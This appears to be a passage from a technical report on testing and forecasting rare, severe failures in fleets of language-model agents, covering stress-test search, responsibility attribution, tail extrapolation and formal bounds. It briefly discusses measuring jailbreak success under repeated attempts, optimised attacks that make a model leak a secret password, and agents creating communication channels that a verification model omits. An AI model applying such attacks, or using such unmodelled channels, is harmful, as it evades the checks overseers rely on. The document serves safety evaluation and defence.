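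Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance is any random influence on the system, such as a gust of wind or a late message. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester can almost always make a simulated car crash, for example by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. A search for any failure would therefore return many that are too unlikely to be worth fixing.

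Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation. The search collects a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close a run came to failure, like the progress score in multilevel splitting. If $R_E$ is large enough, every failed run scores higher than every harmless one. Among failed runs, the most probable one scores highest, because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

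Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried:

1. Reset the simulator to its starting state.
2. Follow the tree from its root. At each point, either try a new random disturbance or repeat the old one with the highest value of $Q+c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. Here $Q$ is the average reward that followed that disturbance, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to that point, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried options.
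3. On leaving the known part of the tree, add a new branch and finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Add up the rewards, update $Q$ along the path, and save the path if it is the best so far.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

### Near-collisions between two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to change or hold their vertical speed. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

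The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Other failures required sudden, aggressive flying. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

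With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these were coordination failures that testing only pairs of aircraft would have missed. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, one aircraft in each pair chooses its manoeuvre first and signals the other not to climb or not to descend. This works for two aircraft, but three cannot all move in opposite directions when the only choices are up and down. Normally, an aircraft that gets conflicting messages stays level and the others fly around it. In these encounters, all three got conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation.

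Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers to guide the design and assess the remaining risk. The developers already knew about the three-aircraft problem and were working on it, as was the team behind TCAS, the older system. Collisions after sudden manoeuvres had no obvious remedy, because earlier warnings might prevent some of them but would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

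To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the researchers ran two simulators on the same random numbers and rewarded failures that occurred with only one of the systems. They kept 27,000 paths in each direction, ten from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone had a near-collision in 28 paths, and TCAS alone had one in 39. These counts are weak evidence about safety because the 28 paths came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Direct simulation of almost 6 million encounters gives better evidence. The probability of a near-collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with the same ACAS X prototype.

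### Disturbing a fleet of agents

To use adaptive stress testing on a fleet, an operator needs a simulator, a list of disturbances and a probability for each one. The list could include faults from MAS-FIRE and other existing fault-injection tools. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) disturbs messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to other software. *MA-Mesh* (2026) stops agents abruptly or corrupts their prompts and messages. Adaptive stress testing would search for the most probable harmful combination of disturbances, instead of testing faults the operator selects, as fault injection does.

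Suppose 1 fleet-run in 10 begins with an ambiguous instruction, which leads two agents to believe the same clean-up job is theirs. The agent that starts first messages the other, but this message gets lost once in 10,000 runs. If both things happen, the agents delete each other's work. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −2.3 and −9.2, which add up to −11.5, the logarithm of 1 in 100,000.

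The same fleet also fails if any three of its 100 other messages are delayed. Each message is delayed in 1 in 1,000 runs, so a particular trio of delays has a total of −20.7, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in a billion. The search would therefore rank the lost message higher. Steps where nothing goes wrong have logarithms near zero and affect both totals about equally.

The ranking's accuracy depends on these probabilities. An operator can count delays and lost messages in the fleet's logs, but has to judge what makes an instruction ambiguous. Shared disturbances, such as a provider outage that stops half the fleet, need separate entries. A search that drew faults independently for each agent, as *MA-Mesh* does, would assign such an outage a probability near zero and never select it.

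Tree search also requires returning to an earlier point and getting the same result. Lee and colleagues did this by replaying the simulator's random numbers. This is harder with language models. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models can give different outputs even on their most deterministic setting, though a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed reproduced its outputs exactly.

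The surrounding software can cause the same problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task, using a fixed script in place of a model. When they restored each state several times, the restored runs agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed all the differences. Operators should therefore compare restored runs with the original, not only with each other.

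### One likely path or many unlikely ones

In the example, the lost-message path is about 10,000 times as probable as any particular trio of delays. But 100 messages form 161,700 possible trios, and the chance that at least three messages are delayed is about 1.5 in 10,000. Delays therefore cause about 15 times as many failures as the lost message. Fixing only the lost-message path, which the search returned, would prevent about 6% of the failures.

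*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. Reading the results of one as results of another can be very misleading. For example, the search, which could choose the pilots' manoeuvres, found near-collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. That is the search's success rate, and it is about a thousand times the probability of a near-collision that direct simulation gave for a later prototype.

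Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failure path separately, not to their combined likelihood. It also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can get stuck on a path that is only better than similar ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that such searches tend to converge on a single failure.

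Which path is most likely also depends on how much detail the operator uses to describe it. If the operator recorded "three delayed messages" as one event, that path would move from far down the list to the top. It therefore makes sense to search repeatedly, group the results by mechanism, and use splitting or importance sampling to estimate how much each group contributes to the probability of failure.

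### Dividing the loss between two agents

After a severe failure, an operator has the log of one bad run and wants to know which agents were responsible. One approach is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose agent A deletes a backup and agent B runs a faulty update that corrupts the database. The operator works out what the loss would have been if one or both agents had done something safe instead.

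| Agents that acted as they did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | 20 |
| Only B | 0 |
| Both | 100 |

Without B's update, the only loss is the 20 units for replacing the backup. If A doesn't delete the backup, it can be used to repair the database with no loss.

An agent's share under the Shapley value is the extra loss it brings when the agents are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If A comes first, A adds 20 and B adds 80. If B comes first, B adds nothing and A adds 100. A's share is $(20+100)/2=60$ and B's is $(80+0)/2=40$. The shares always add up to the total loss.

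For $n$ agents, let $v(S)$ be the loss when only the agents in group $S$ act as they did. Agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

### When, who and what

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied this formula to individual actions, then added up the shares by time step, by agent and by type of action. Calculating exact shares for hundreds of actions is impossible in practice, so they estimated them by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the actions. The estimates were very accurate in small cases with 20 actions, where they could compute the exact shares.

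The researchers used three simulations. In one, ten agents worked and spent money in an economy. In another, ten agents traded in a financial market, and in the third, twenty posted and reacted on a social network. An extreme event occurred when a measure of risk crossed a threshold set by experts. The researchers measured risk by the unpredictability of inflation in the economy, the unpredictability of prices in the market and the spread of opinions in the network. For each simulation and each of five language models, all now old, they analysed five runs that had ended in an extreme event.

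In the economy, the actions responsible for most of the risk came early, with an average of 46% to 79% of the run remaining, depending on the model. In the social network, almost all of the risk built up at the end. If this is right, an alarm based only on recent actions would miss the origin of the economic events.

The evidence about agents is weaker. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, based on average Gini coefficients of 0.33 to 0.61, where 0 means that all agents contribute equally. But the coefficient would be 0.5 if responsibility were shared equally by five of ten agents, which is not a small subset. Tang and colleagues also conclude that agents tend to raise or lower risk together. Their score for this in the market was between 0.25 and 0.35, but ten agents with contributions of equal size and random direction would score about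 0.25.

Tang and colleagues checked the shares by replacing the ten actions that had the highest shares with safe ones and measuring how much the risk fell. The ranges cover the five models.

| Simulation | Fall in risk, ten highest-scoring actions | Fall in risk, ten random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1% to 57% | −17% to 20% |
| Financial market | 51% to 78% | −5% to 8% |
| Social network | 9% to 40% | 3% to 15% |

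The Shapley shares clearly identified influential actions, especially in the market, and usually did better than the other methods tested. They failed in some settings, such as the economy with the model Qwen-Plus, where replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%. Because the researchers selected only runs with extreme events, the results can't show whether the same actions are also common in runs that end well.

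### Following risk from message to message

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, took a different approach. Their model, IE-Prop, learns from many finished runs to estimate the probability that each agent made an error. For every message, it estimates one effect on the receiver if the sender was right, $\delta^0$, and another if the sender was wrong, $\delta^1$. It weights the two by the sender's own estimated risk $r_p$:

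$$r_v=\sigma\Bigl(b_v+\sum_p\bigl[(1-r_p)\,\delta^0_{pv}+r_p\,\delta^1_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $b_v$ reflects the receiver's own uncertainty, the sum runs over every agent that sent it a message, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

Suppose a receiver has $b_v=-2$, which alone means a 12% risk of error, and gets a message from a sender that is 80% likely to be wrong. If the receiver appears to accept the message, with $\delta^0=-0.5$ and $\delta^1=2$, its risk rises to 38%. If it appears to spot the mistake, so that $\delta^1=-1$, its risk falls to 5%. IE-Prop can therefore represent the corrections that Jamshidi and colleagues saw in their chains of agents, unlike an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, in which a riskier sender could never lower the receiver's risk.

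The measured gains are modest. Ganguly and colleagues tested groups of four agents on mathematics, medical and general questions. They scored each method by how often it assigned a higher risk to wrong final answers than to right ones; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a version that used only the final agent's output and uncertainty. In chains, carrying risk forward from all earlier agents raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

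IE-Prop did not always beat PropUQ-MAS. In chains of the largest model tested, PropUQ-MAS did better with two of the three measures of uncertainty. On question types that IE-Prop had not trained on, the two methods did not clearly differ in seven of nine comparisons. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Of the two attribution methods, Tang and colleagues' analyses one known disaster in detail but requires a simulator, while IE-Prop needs only logs and can help an operator decide which finished runs to check. However, IE-Prop learns from labelled errors, and a fleet with one disaster in 100,000 runs would provide almost no examples of the errors that lead to disasters.

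### Would a change have prevented the failure?

An agent's share of the responsibility can differ from the loss an operator could have avoided by stopping that agent. In the backup example, A's share is 60 of the 100 units lost, but stopping A would have saved all 100. Stopping B, whose share is 40, would have saved 80.

An agent's share can also be larger than the loss that stopping it would have prevented. If either of two agents alone would have caused the full loss of 100, each gets a share of 50, but stopping only one would have prevented none of the loss. Something like this may have happened in the Hugging Face incident, where two agents independently founded message boards. The first founder might get a large share of the responsibility, but stopping it would probably not have kept the agents apart.

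Tang and colleagues' calculation also leaves out how agents would have reacted. In their altered runs, every action is either a replay of the original or a safe substitute, so no agent makes a new decision when its circumstances change. For example, a trader that sold because prices were collapsing would still sell after the researchers removed the cause of the collapse. Their check on the top ten actions works the same way.

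Shah's method holds the earlier steps fixed, has the agent make one decision again, and runs the rest of the task many times. It identifies the cause as the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. After that step, the agent is committed to the failure. This result is closer to what an operator needs to know, but Shah validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

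Rerunning a step with a new decision can still mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. Each step looks fully responsible if the other mistake stays in place, but may look almost irrelevant if both decisions are redrawn. Shah therefore also computes Shapley values, which divide responsibility among the steps. In a test where two steps were equally responsible, the values were 0.44 and 0.45. Shapley values show that the steps acted together, while the reruns show which single change would have been enough to prevent the failure.

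IE-Prop does not run such a test, and Ganguly and colleagues state that its effects are predictive associations, not causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should restore the run from an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. They also call for comparing the results with continuations in which nothing was changed, and for measuring how closely the restored run matches the original.

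Such a test can need fairly few runs if it starts close to the failure. Suppose half of the continuations from a saved state end in disaster. If a proposed fix cuts that rate to 5%, twenty continuations with the fix and twenty without it would usually be enough to detect the improvement. The fix might reduce failures across the whole fleet by much less, because most failures may never pass through that state.

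## Can observed failures predict worse ones?

A fleet of agents that has never had a disaster has usually had many smaller losses, and its operator may hope to use them to forecast a disaster. Extreme value theory does this by fitting a curve to the largest recorded losses and extending it to larger ones. The method needs no simulator or list of possible faults, but it assumes that future losses will follow the same pattern as past ones.

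### Extending the tail

The operator chooses a high threshold $u$ and keeps only the runs that lost more than that. For a wide range of loss distributions, the amount $y$ by which these runs exceed a high enough threshold roughly follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(L>u+y\mid L>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$, in units of loss, sets how far a run that crosses the threshold typically exceeds it. The shape $\xi$ has no units and sets how quickly larger losses become rare. When $\xi=0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, like a power of the loss. When $\xi$ is negative, no loss can exceed $u-\sigma/\xi$.

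If a run exceeds the threshold with probability $G(u)$, the loss that it exceeds with some smaller probability $p$ is

$$x_p=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{G(u)}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

or $u+\sigma\ln(G(u)/p)$ when the shape is 0.

Suppose that 1% of runs lose more than 100 units and that the scale is 50.

| Shape | Loss exceeded once in 200 runs | Once in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 | Average loss in runs above 100 |
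|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 129 | 168 | 197 | 133 |
| 0 | 135 | 215 | 445 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 316 | 3,162 | 200 |
| 1 | 150 | 550 | 50,050 | infinite |

The four fleets look much alike once in 200 runs. Once in 100,000 runs, their losses differ by a factor of about 250.

### How many large losses fix the shape?

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimated shape as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of losses above the threshold. In the example, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 such losses. If the true shape is 0.5, the estimate will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.79. Even if the operator knew that the scale was exactly 50, the estimated once-in-100,000 loss would be about 880 units at the lower shape and 15,000 at the higher one.

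Estimating the shape to within 0.1 takes about 86,000 runs, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 350,000. After 350,000 runs, the fleet has probably exceeded the loss expected once in 100,000 runs three or four times, so the operator hardly needs to extrapolate.

Zhou had this problem with toxicity scores for a language model's answers to 2,000 prompts, where 100 scores were above the threshold. The estimated shape was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the shape by 0.28, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The fits to the small samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

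At a shape of 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, and so is the expected shortfall. Any real fleet's losses have a limit, but the average then depends heavily on where that limit is. With a shape of 1.5 in the example, runs above the threshold lose about 3,100 units on average if the limit is a million units, and about 31,000 if it is a billion. The average over past runs will usually be too low, because most of the true average comes from losses that have not happened yet.

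Such shapes occur in real data. In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) fitted a curve to the larger insured losses from US catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. Their fit corresponds to a shape of about 1.03.

### Forecasting from near misses

An operator that has recorded no serious losses can still extrapolate from near misses if every run has a continuous score for how close it came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for single models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They scored each query by its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a safe answer in every test may still have a $p$ of one in a million.

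Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each query's probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate what fraction of queries score at least as high as each.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
4. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, extend the line to the fraction $1/n$ and convert the score back to a probability.

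Extrapolating along a straight line means assuming that the scores have a tail of shape 0. Suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least 1 in $10^6$, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 1 in $10^4$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

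Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The largest of these sets was 900 times the size of the smallest sample.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Larger test sets reduced the error.

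Most of these forecasts used a proxy for harm, such as the probability of a specific sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. In a smaller test, the researchers instead sampled many answers per query and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only about 0.17 orders of magnitude, over at most 10,000 queries. Angell and colleagues later replaced the proxies with direct estimates of harm from importance sampling. They used 30% of their queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, which involves very little extrapolation.

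A different kind of forecast extrapolates from a few attempts at each request to many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution to model how the probability that an attempt succeeds varies between requests. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. A fleet of agents that repeats the same few jobs thousands of times would pose a similar problem.

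The straight-line method did worse on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic messages from real users, scoring each message by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts: random noise tends to push the forecast up, curvature in the true tail can push it either way, and a rare kind of input missing from the test set pushes it down. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to its 44 scores can't account for these attacks.

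Their remedy is to train the model until its worst scores fall on the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk, so they recommend checking the trained model with other measurements.

### What a forecast for fleets would need

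The same method could work for a fleet if jobs took the place of queries. The operator would need the probability of a severe failure for each job in a sample, and couldn't compute it in a single pass. In the earlier example of multilevel splitting, estimating one probability of 1 in 100,000 cost up to $225,000, so 1,000 such estimates could cost $225 million. The true cost should be much lower, since the method uses only the ten highest scores and fleets fail more often on the most dangerous jobs. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries unlikely to reach the top ten.

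It would take fewer resources to score each run by its worst point, such as the longest queue or the largest number of agents that had failed at once. The score doesn't have to be a probability. Schwarzer and Niekum also forecast the worst regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Their training cut the squared error of that forecast 14-fold. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* records a risk score for every step of a workflow, and the highest could serve as the run's score.

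The operator would also have to know what score corresponds to a disaster. To help find it, the operator could restart simulated runs from high-scoring states and count how many end in disaster. The sampled jobs must include rare kinds in realistic proportions, and the records must show which runs shared a model version, a tool or an outage. Nobody appears to have published this kind of forecast for a fleet of language-model agents.

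### When the pattern changes

The standard-error formula assumes that the large losses are independent. If the 100 losses in the example came from ten bad days, they might contain little more information than ten separate losses. The 95% range for the shape would then run from about −0.4 to 1.4, which includes values that imply a hard limit on losses and values that imply an infinite average loss.

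A storm in Venezuela in December 1999 shows how much clustering matters. Rainfall on three successive days was 120, 410 and 290 millimetres at one airport, where the previous daily record since 1961 was 140. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, a survey of research on extreme events, report that standard models could not account for the storm, partly because they handled clusters of wet days badly. A later model sorted the rainfall into three types, and only the type made up of long wet spells had a heavy tail.

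A forecast, like a bound from clean runs, can become outdated when the model or the mix of jobs changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also proved that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ arbitrarily much far enough out in the tail, so an old forecast may no longer hold even if average scores are similar.

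Extrapolation can also overestimate severe failures, because hard limits cap their size. A fleet of 100 agents can't lose 3,000 of them. Cascades can run out of resources too. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff in their cascade sizes to context limits, token budgets and coordination overhead. Such limits are hard to predict. Sornette and Ouillon note that it is often impossible to distinguish a pure power law from one that eventually bends down, even with a large dataset, because the two differ only where there are few observations.

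A limit on the score can also distort the estimated tail shape. Zhou's toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and for four models they gave shape estimates between 0.9 and 1.2, which would normally indicate very heavy tails. After converting the scores to an unbounded scale and raising the threshold, Zhou found shapes between −0.18 and 0.

### Are severe failures larger versions of small ones?

The 100-agent fleet with a shared trigger shows a more serious problem. The trigger occurs once in 1,000 runs and makes about 90 agents fail. In 500 runs there is a 61% chance that it never appears, and the worst run will then probably have four or five failed agents. A curve that fits those runs well would predict about five failed agents in a once-in-1,000 run. The small failures contain no information about the large one, because they have a different cause.

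Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that many systems produce extreme events that do not belong to the same population as the smaller ones. He calls these events dragon kings. The "king" refers to royal fortunes, which can be far larger than the distribution of everyone else's wealth would suggest. He attributes dragon kings to an amplifying mechanism that is weak or absent in ordinary events. The opposing view is that catastrophes are small events that happened not to stop growing.

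Some of the proposed mechanisms could plausibly occur in fleets. In simulations of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface, stiffer springs make all the blocks slip together far more often than one would predict from the pattern of smaller slips. In a model of a market with more traders than strategies, many traders hold the same strategy and all buy or sell at once when it starts to succeed. A fleet of agents that share one model resembles that market.

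Janczura and Weron object that whether an event counts as a dragon king depends on which curve one fits. When they fitted a curve to all the US catastrophe losses, two of the three largest (Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of September 11, 2001) looked like outliers. When they fitted only the larger losses, none did. The same happened with falls in the NASDAQ share index. But some events still looked like outliers under this stricter test, including jumps in Australian electricity prices at most hours of the day.

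Sornette and Ouillon reply that no outliers will appear among the largest tenth of events if the curve is fitted only to those events. They also take the need for two different curves as evidence of two mechanisms. That inference is too strong, because a single distribution with a heavier tail might fit all the data, as Janczura and Weron suggest for the share index. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases and the question as still open for earthquakes.

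Whichever side is right, a curve fitted mostly to small losses can badly understate the worst ones, and this matters more to an operator than settling the disagreement. Fitting only the largest losses helps if the record contains enough of them, but in the trigger example it probably contains none. The tests in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) can detect even a single dragon king in a small sample, but only after it has happened.

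Sornette also claims dragon kings are partly predictable, because the system often approaches a tipping point first. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he says his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in US property prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Janczura and Weron call the general claim controversial. A few successful warnings can't settle the matter without a count of false alarms and missed crashes.

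An operator who understands the mechanism may do better to extrapolate from the disturbances than from the losses. The server in the earlier overload example recovered from a half-second stop but not from a three-second one. The operator could not predict an outage lasting hours from a record of short delays, but could use a record of how long the stops lasted to estimate how often to expect one of three seconds. The queue calculation shows what would happen after such a stop.

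### Checking a forecast

Jones et al. and Schwarzer and Niekum both checked their forecasts by fitting the line to a small part of the data and predicting the worst case in a much larger part. An operator with records of 101,000 runs could fit the line to 1,000 of them and forecast the loss that 1 run in 10,000 exceeds. If the forecast is right, about ten of the other 100,000 runs should exceed that loss. If 30 do, the forecast is too low. Repeating this with many splits would show how often the method underestimates.

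Random splits are too easy a test because they put runs from the same day and model version in both the fitting and test sets. Fitting the curve to earlier months and forecasting later ones would test whether it still holds after model updates. Fitting it to fleets of 10 and 20 agents and forecasting the losses of fleets of 40 would test whether it holds for larger fleets. Forecasts that work at 40 agents could still fail at 400, since a cascade's reproduction number might pass 1 somewhere in between.

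The estimated shape should also stay roughly the same when the threshold moves. Zhou compared four models at five thresholds, and only one pair appeared to differ in shape, at a single threshold. That result failed Zhou's stability check, which requires the shape to change by no more than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

These checks can't reveal a failure mechanism that never appears in the data. If the operator knows of one, such as an expired shared login, they have to estimate its probability separately and add it to the forecast.

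## Can frequency and severity be bounded in advance?

A forecast of the worst failures can be too low with no sign to the operator that it is. A bound is a limit that the true frequency or severity can't exceed if the bound's assumptions hold. Some bounds follow from probability theory alone. Others come from analysing a fleet's design, or from limits that software enforces while the fleet runs.

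### Bounds that need no independence

Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ fails in a run. However the agents' failures are related,

$$P(\text{any agent fails})\le\sum_i p_i,\qquad P(\text{all agents fail})\le\min_i p_i .$$

The sum can only be too high, because it counts a run twice if two agents fail in it. The second bound holds because the agents can't all fail unless the most reliable one does. A third bound covers the cases in between. The average number of failed agents per run is $\sum_i p_i$, and a high chance of losing $k$ agents would push that average up, so

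$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ agents fail})\le\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i .$$

The table applies these bounds to the earlier fleet of 100 agents that each fail in 1% of runs.

| | Independent agents | Shared trigger | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 63% | 60% | 100% |
| At least 50 agents fail | 6 in $10^{72}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| All 100 agents fail | 1 in $10^{200}$ | 1 in 38 million | 1% |

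The bounds are very loose, but the individual failure rates alone don't imply tighter ones. If a random 50 of 100 agents fail together in 2% of runs and none fail otherwise, each agent fails in 1% of runs. To prove a bound below 2%, an operator has to know something about how the failures are related.

Adding up the agents' individual failure probabilities gives a more useful bound when those failures are rare. If each of 100 agents causes a disaster in at most one run in a million, disasters caused by individual agents occur in at most one run in 10,000. The figure would be almost the same if the failures were independent.

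However, the sum covers only the failures included in it. In the price-cache example, each agent's change was correct, so the sum of their individual failure rates was zero, yet the shop still showed wrong prices. An operator can add a term for each pair or trio of agents, but will miss any way of failing that nobody thought to list.

Losses have a similar bound. If $E[L]$ is the average loss per run, then $P(L\ge x)\le E[L]/x$. Fleet B, which loses 100,000 units in one run out of 100,000, reaches this limit exactly at $x = 100{,}000$. But using the bound requires knowing $E[L]$, which can't be determined from a record with no failures.

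A hard cap on the loss per run solves this problem. Suppose 3,000 runs without a loss show, with 95% confidence, that losses occur in at most 0.1% of runs, and the fleet's design caps the loss at 5,000 units per run. The average loss is then at most 5 units per run, and the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of runs is at most 500 units. Both limits are needed, because the test runs bound only how often losses occur and the cap bounds only their size.

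### Proofs about small fleets

In probabilistic model checking, the operator lists every state the fleet can be in and the probability of each move between states. A program then calculates the probability of ever reaching a failure state.

Imagine a fleet that is working. At each step it has a 1% chance of finishing the job and a 0.01% chance of getting into trouble. From trouble, it returns to work with probability 0.95 and collapses with probability 0.05. If $x_W$ and $x_T$ are the chances of eventual collapse from the two states, then

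$$x_W=0.9899\,x_W+0.0001\,x_T,\qquad x_T=0.95\,x_W+0.05 .$$

The solution is $x_W\approx 0.0005$, so about 1 run in 2,000 ends in collapse. The method doesn't use sampling, so this result has no sampling error.

The program can also handle choices whose probabilities are unknown. If agents in trouble can either retry, with a 5% chance of collapse, or wait, with a 1% chance, the program calculates the risk as if they always retry. This gives an upper bound that holds whichever they choose. The bound still holds if a model update changes which option the agents tend to choose, whereas a record of clean runs may no longer apply.

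The number of states limits the method. Twenty agents with ten states each have $10^{20}$ joint states. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each state matters, which leaves about 10 million combinations. But the state of a language-model agent includes everything it has read, so the operator has to reduce it to a few categories such as "waiting" or "holding a file". The proof covers the real fleet only if the simplified model allows for everything the agents can do. Like a simulator, the model can leave out a channel the agents create for themselves.

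Some proofs work for fleets of any size. For example, suppose agents in a ring each need two shared files, one on either side. If every agent picks up the file on its left and waits for the other, none can continue, which is a deadlock. Deadlock is impossible, however many agents there are, if the files are numbered and every agent must take its lower-numbered file first. The agent holding the highest-numbered file in use can always continue, because any file it still needs has a higher number and is therefore free.

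*DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents in a similar situation. When five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had to act at the same moment without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs. Adding an ordering rule to the prompt brought the rate close to zero. So did a rule that made the agents act differently from one another.

Agents may not follow a prompt that tells them to request files in a fixed order. Thirty runs without a deadlock would still be consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three. If the software that hands out the files refuses requests made in the wrong order, the proof that this ordering prevents deadlock applies whatever the agents do.

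### Why safe agents can form an unsafe fleet

Assume-guarantee contracts break a proof about a fleet into smaller ones. Each agent's contract specifies what the agent will do if certain assumptions about the others hold. The operator checks each agent against its contract, then checks that every assumption follows from another agent's guarantee. Each agent's guarantee at one step should depend only on what the others did at earlier steps, to avoid circular reasoning.

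For example, suppose a server is guaranteed to answer within a second if it receives at most 1,000 requests a second, and each of 20 agents is guaranteed to send at most 40 requests a second, counting retries. The total can't exceed 800, so the server's guarantee applies. If the fleet grows to 30 agents, the total could reach 1,200, and the guarantee can no longer be relied on even though no individual agent has changed.

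If the contracts together rule out a disaster, a disaster requires at least one broken contract. Suppose each of the 21 contracts above fails in at most one run in a million. The chance of a disaster in any run is then at most 21 in a million, even if the failures are not independent. Unlike the sum of the agents' own failure rates, this bound also covers failures of interaction, because the proof that the contracts rule out a disaster already accounts for how the agents interact.

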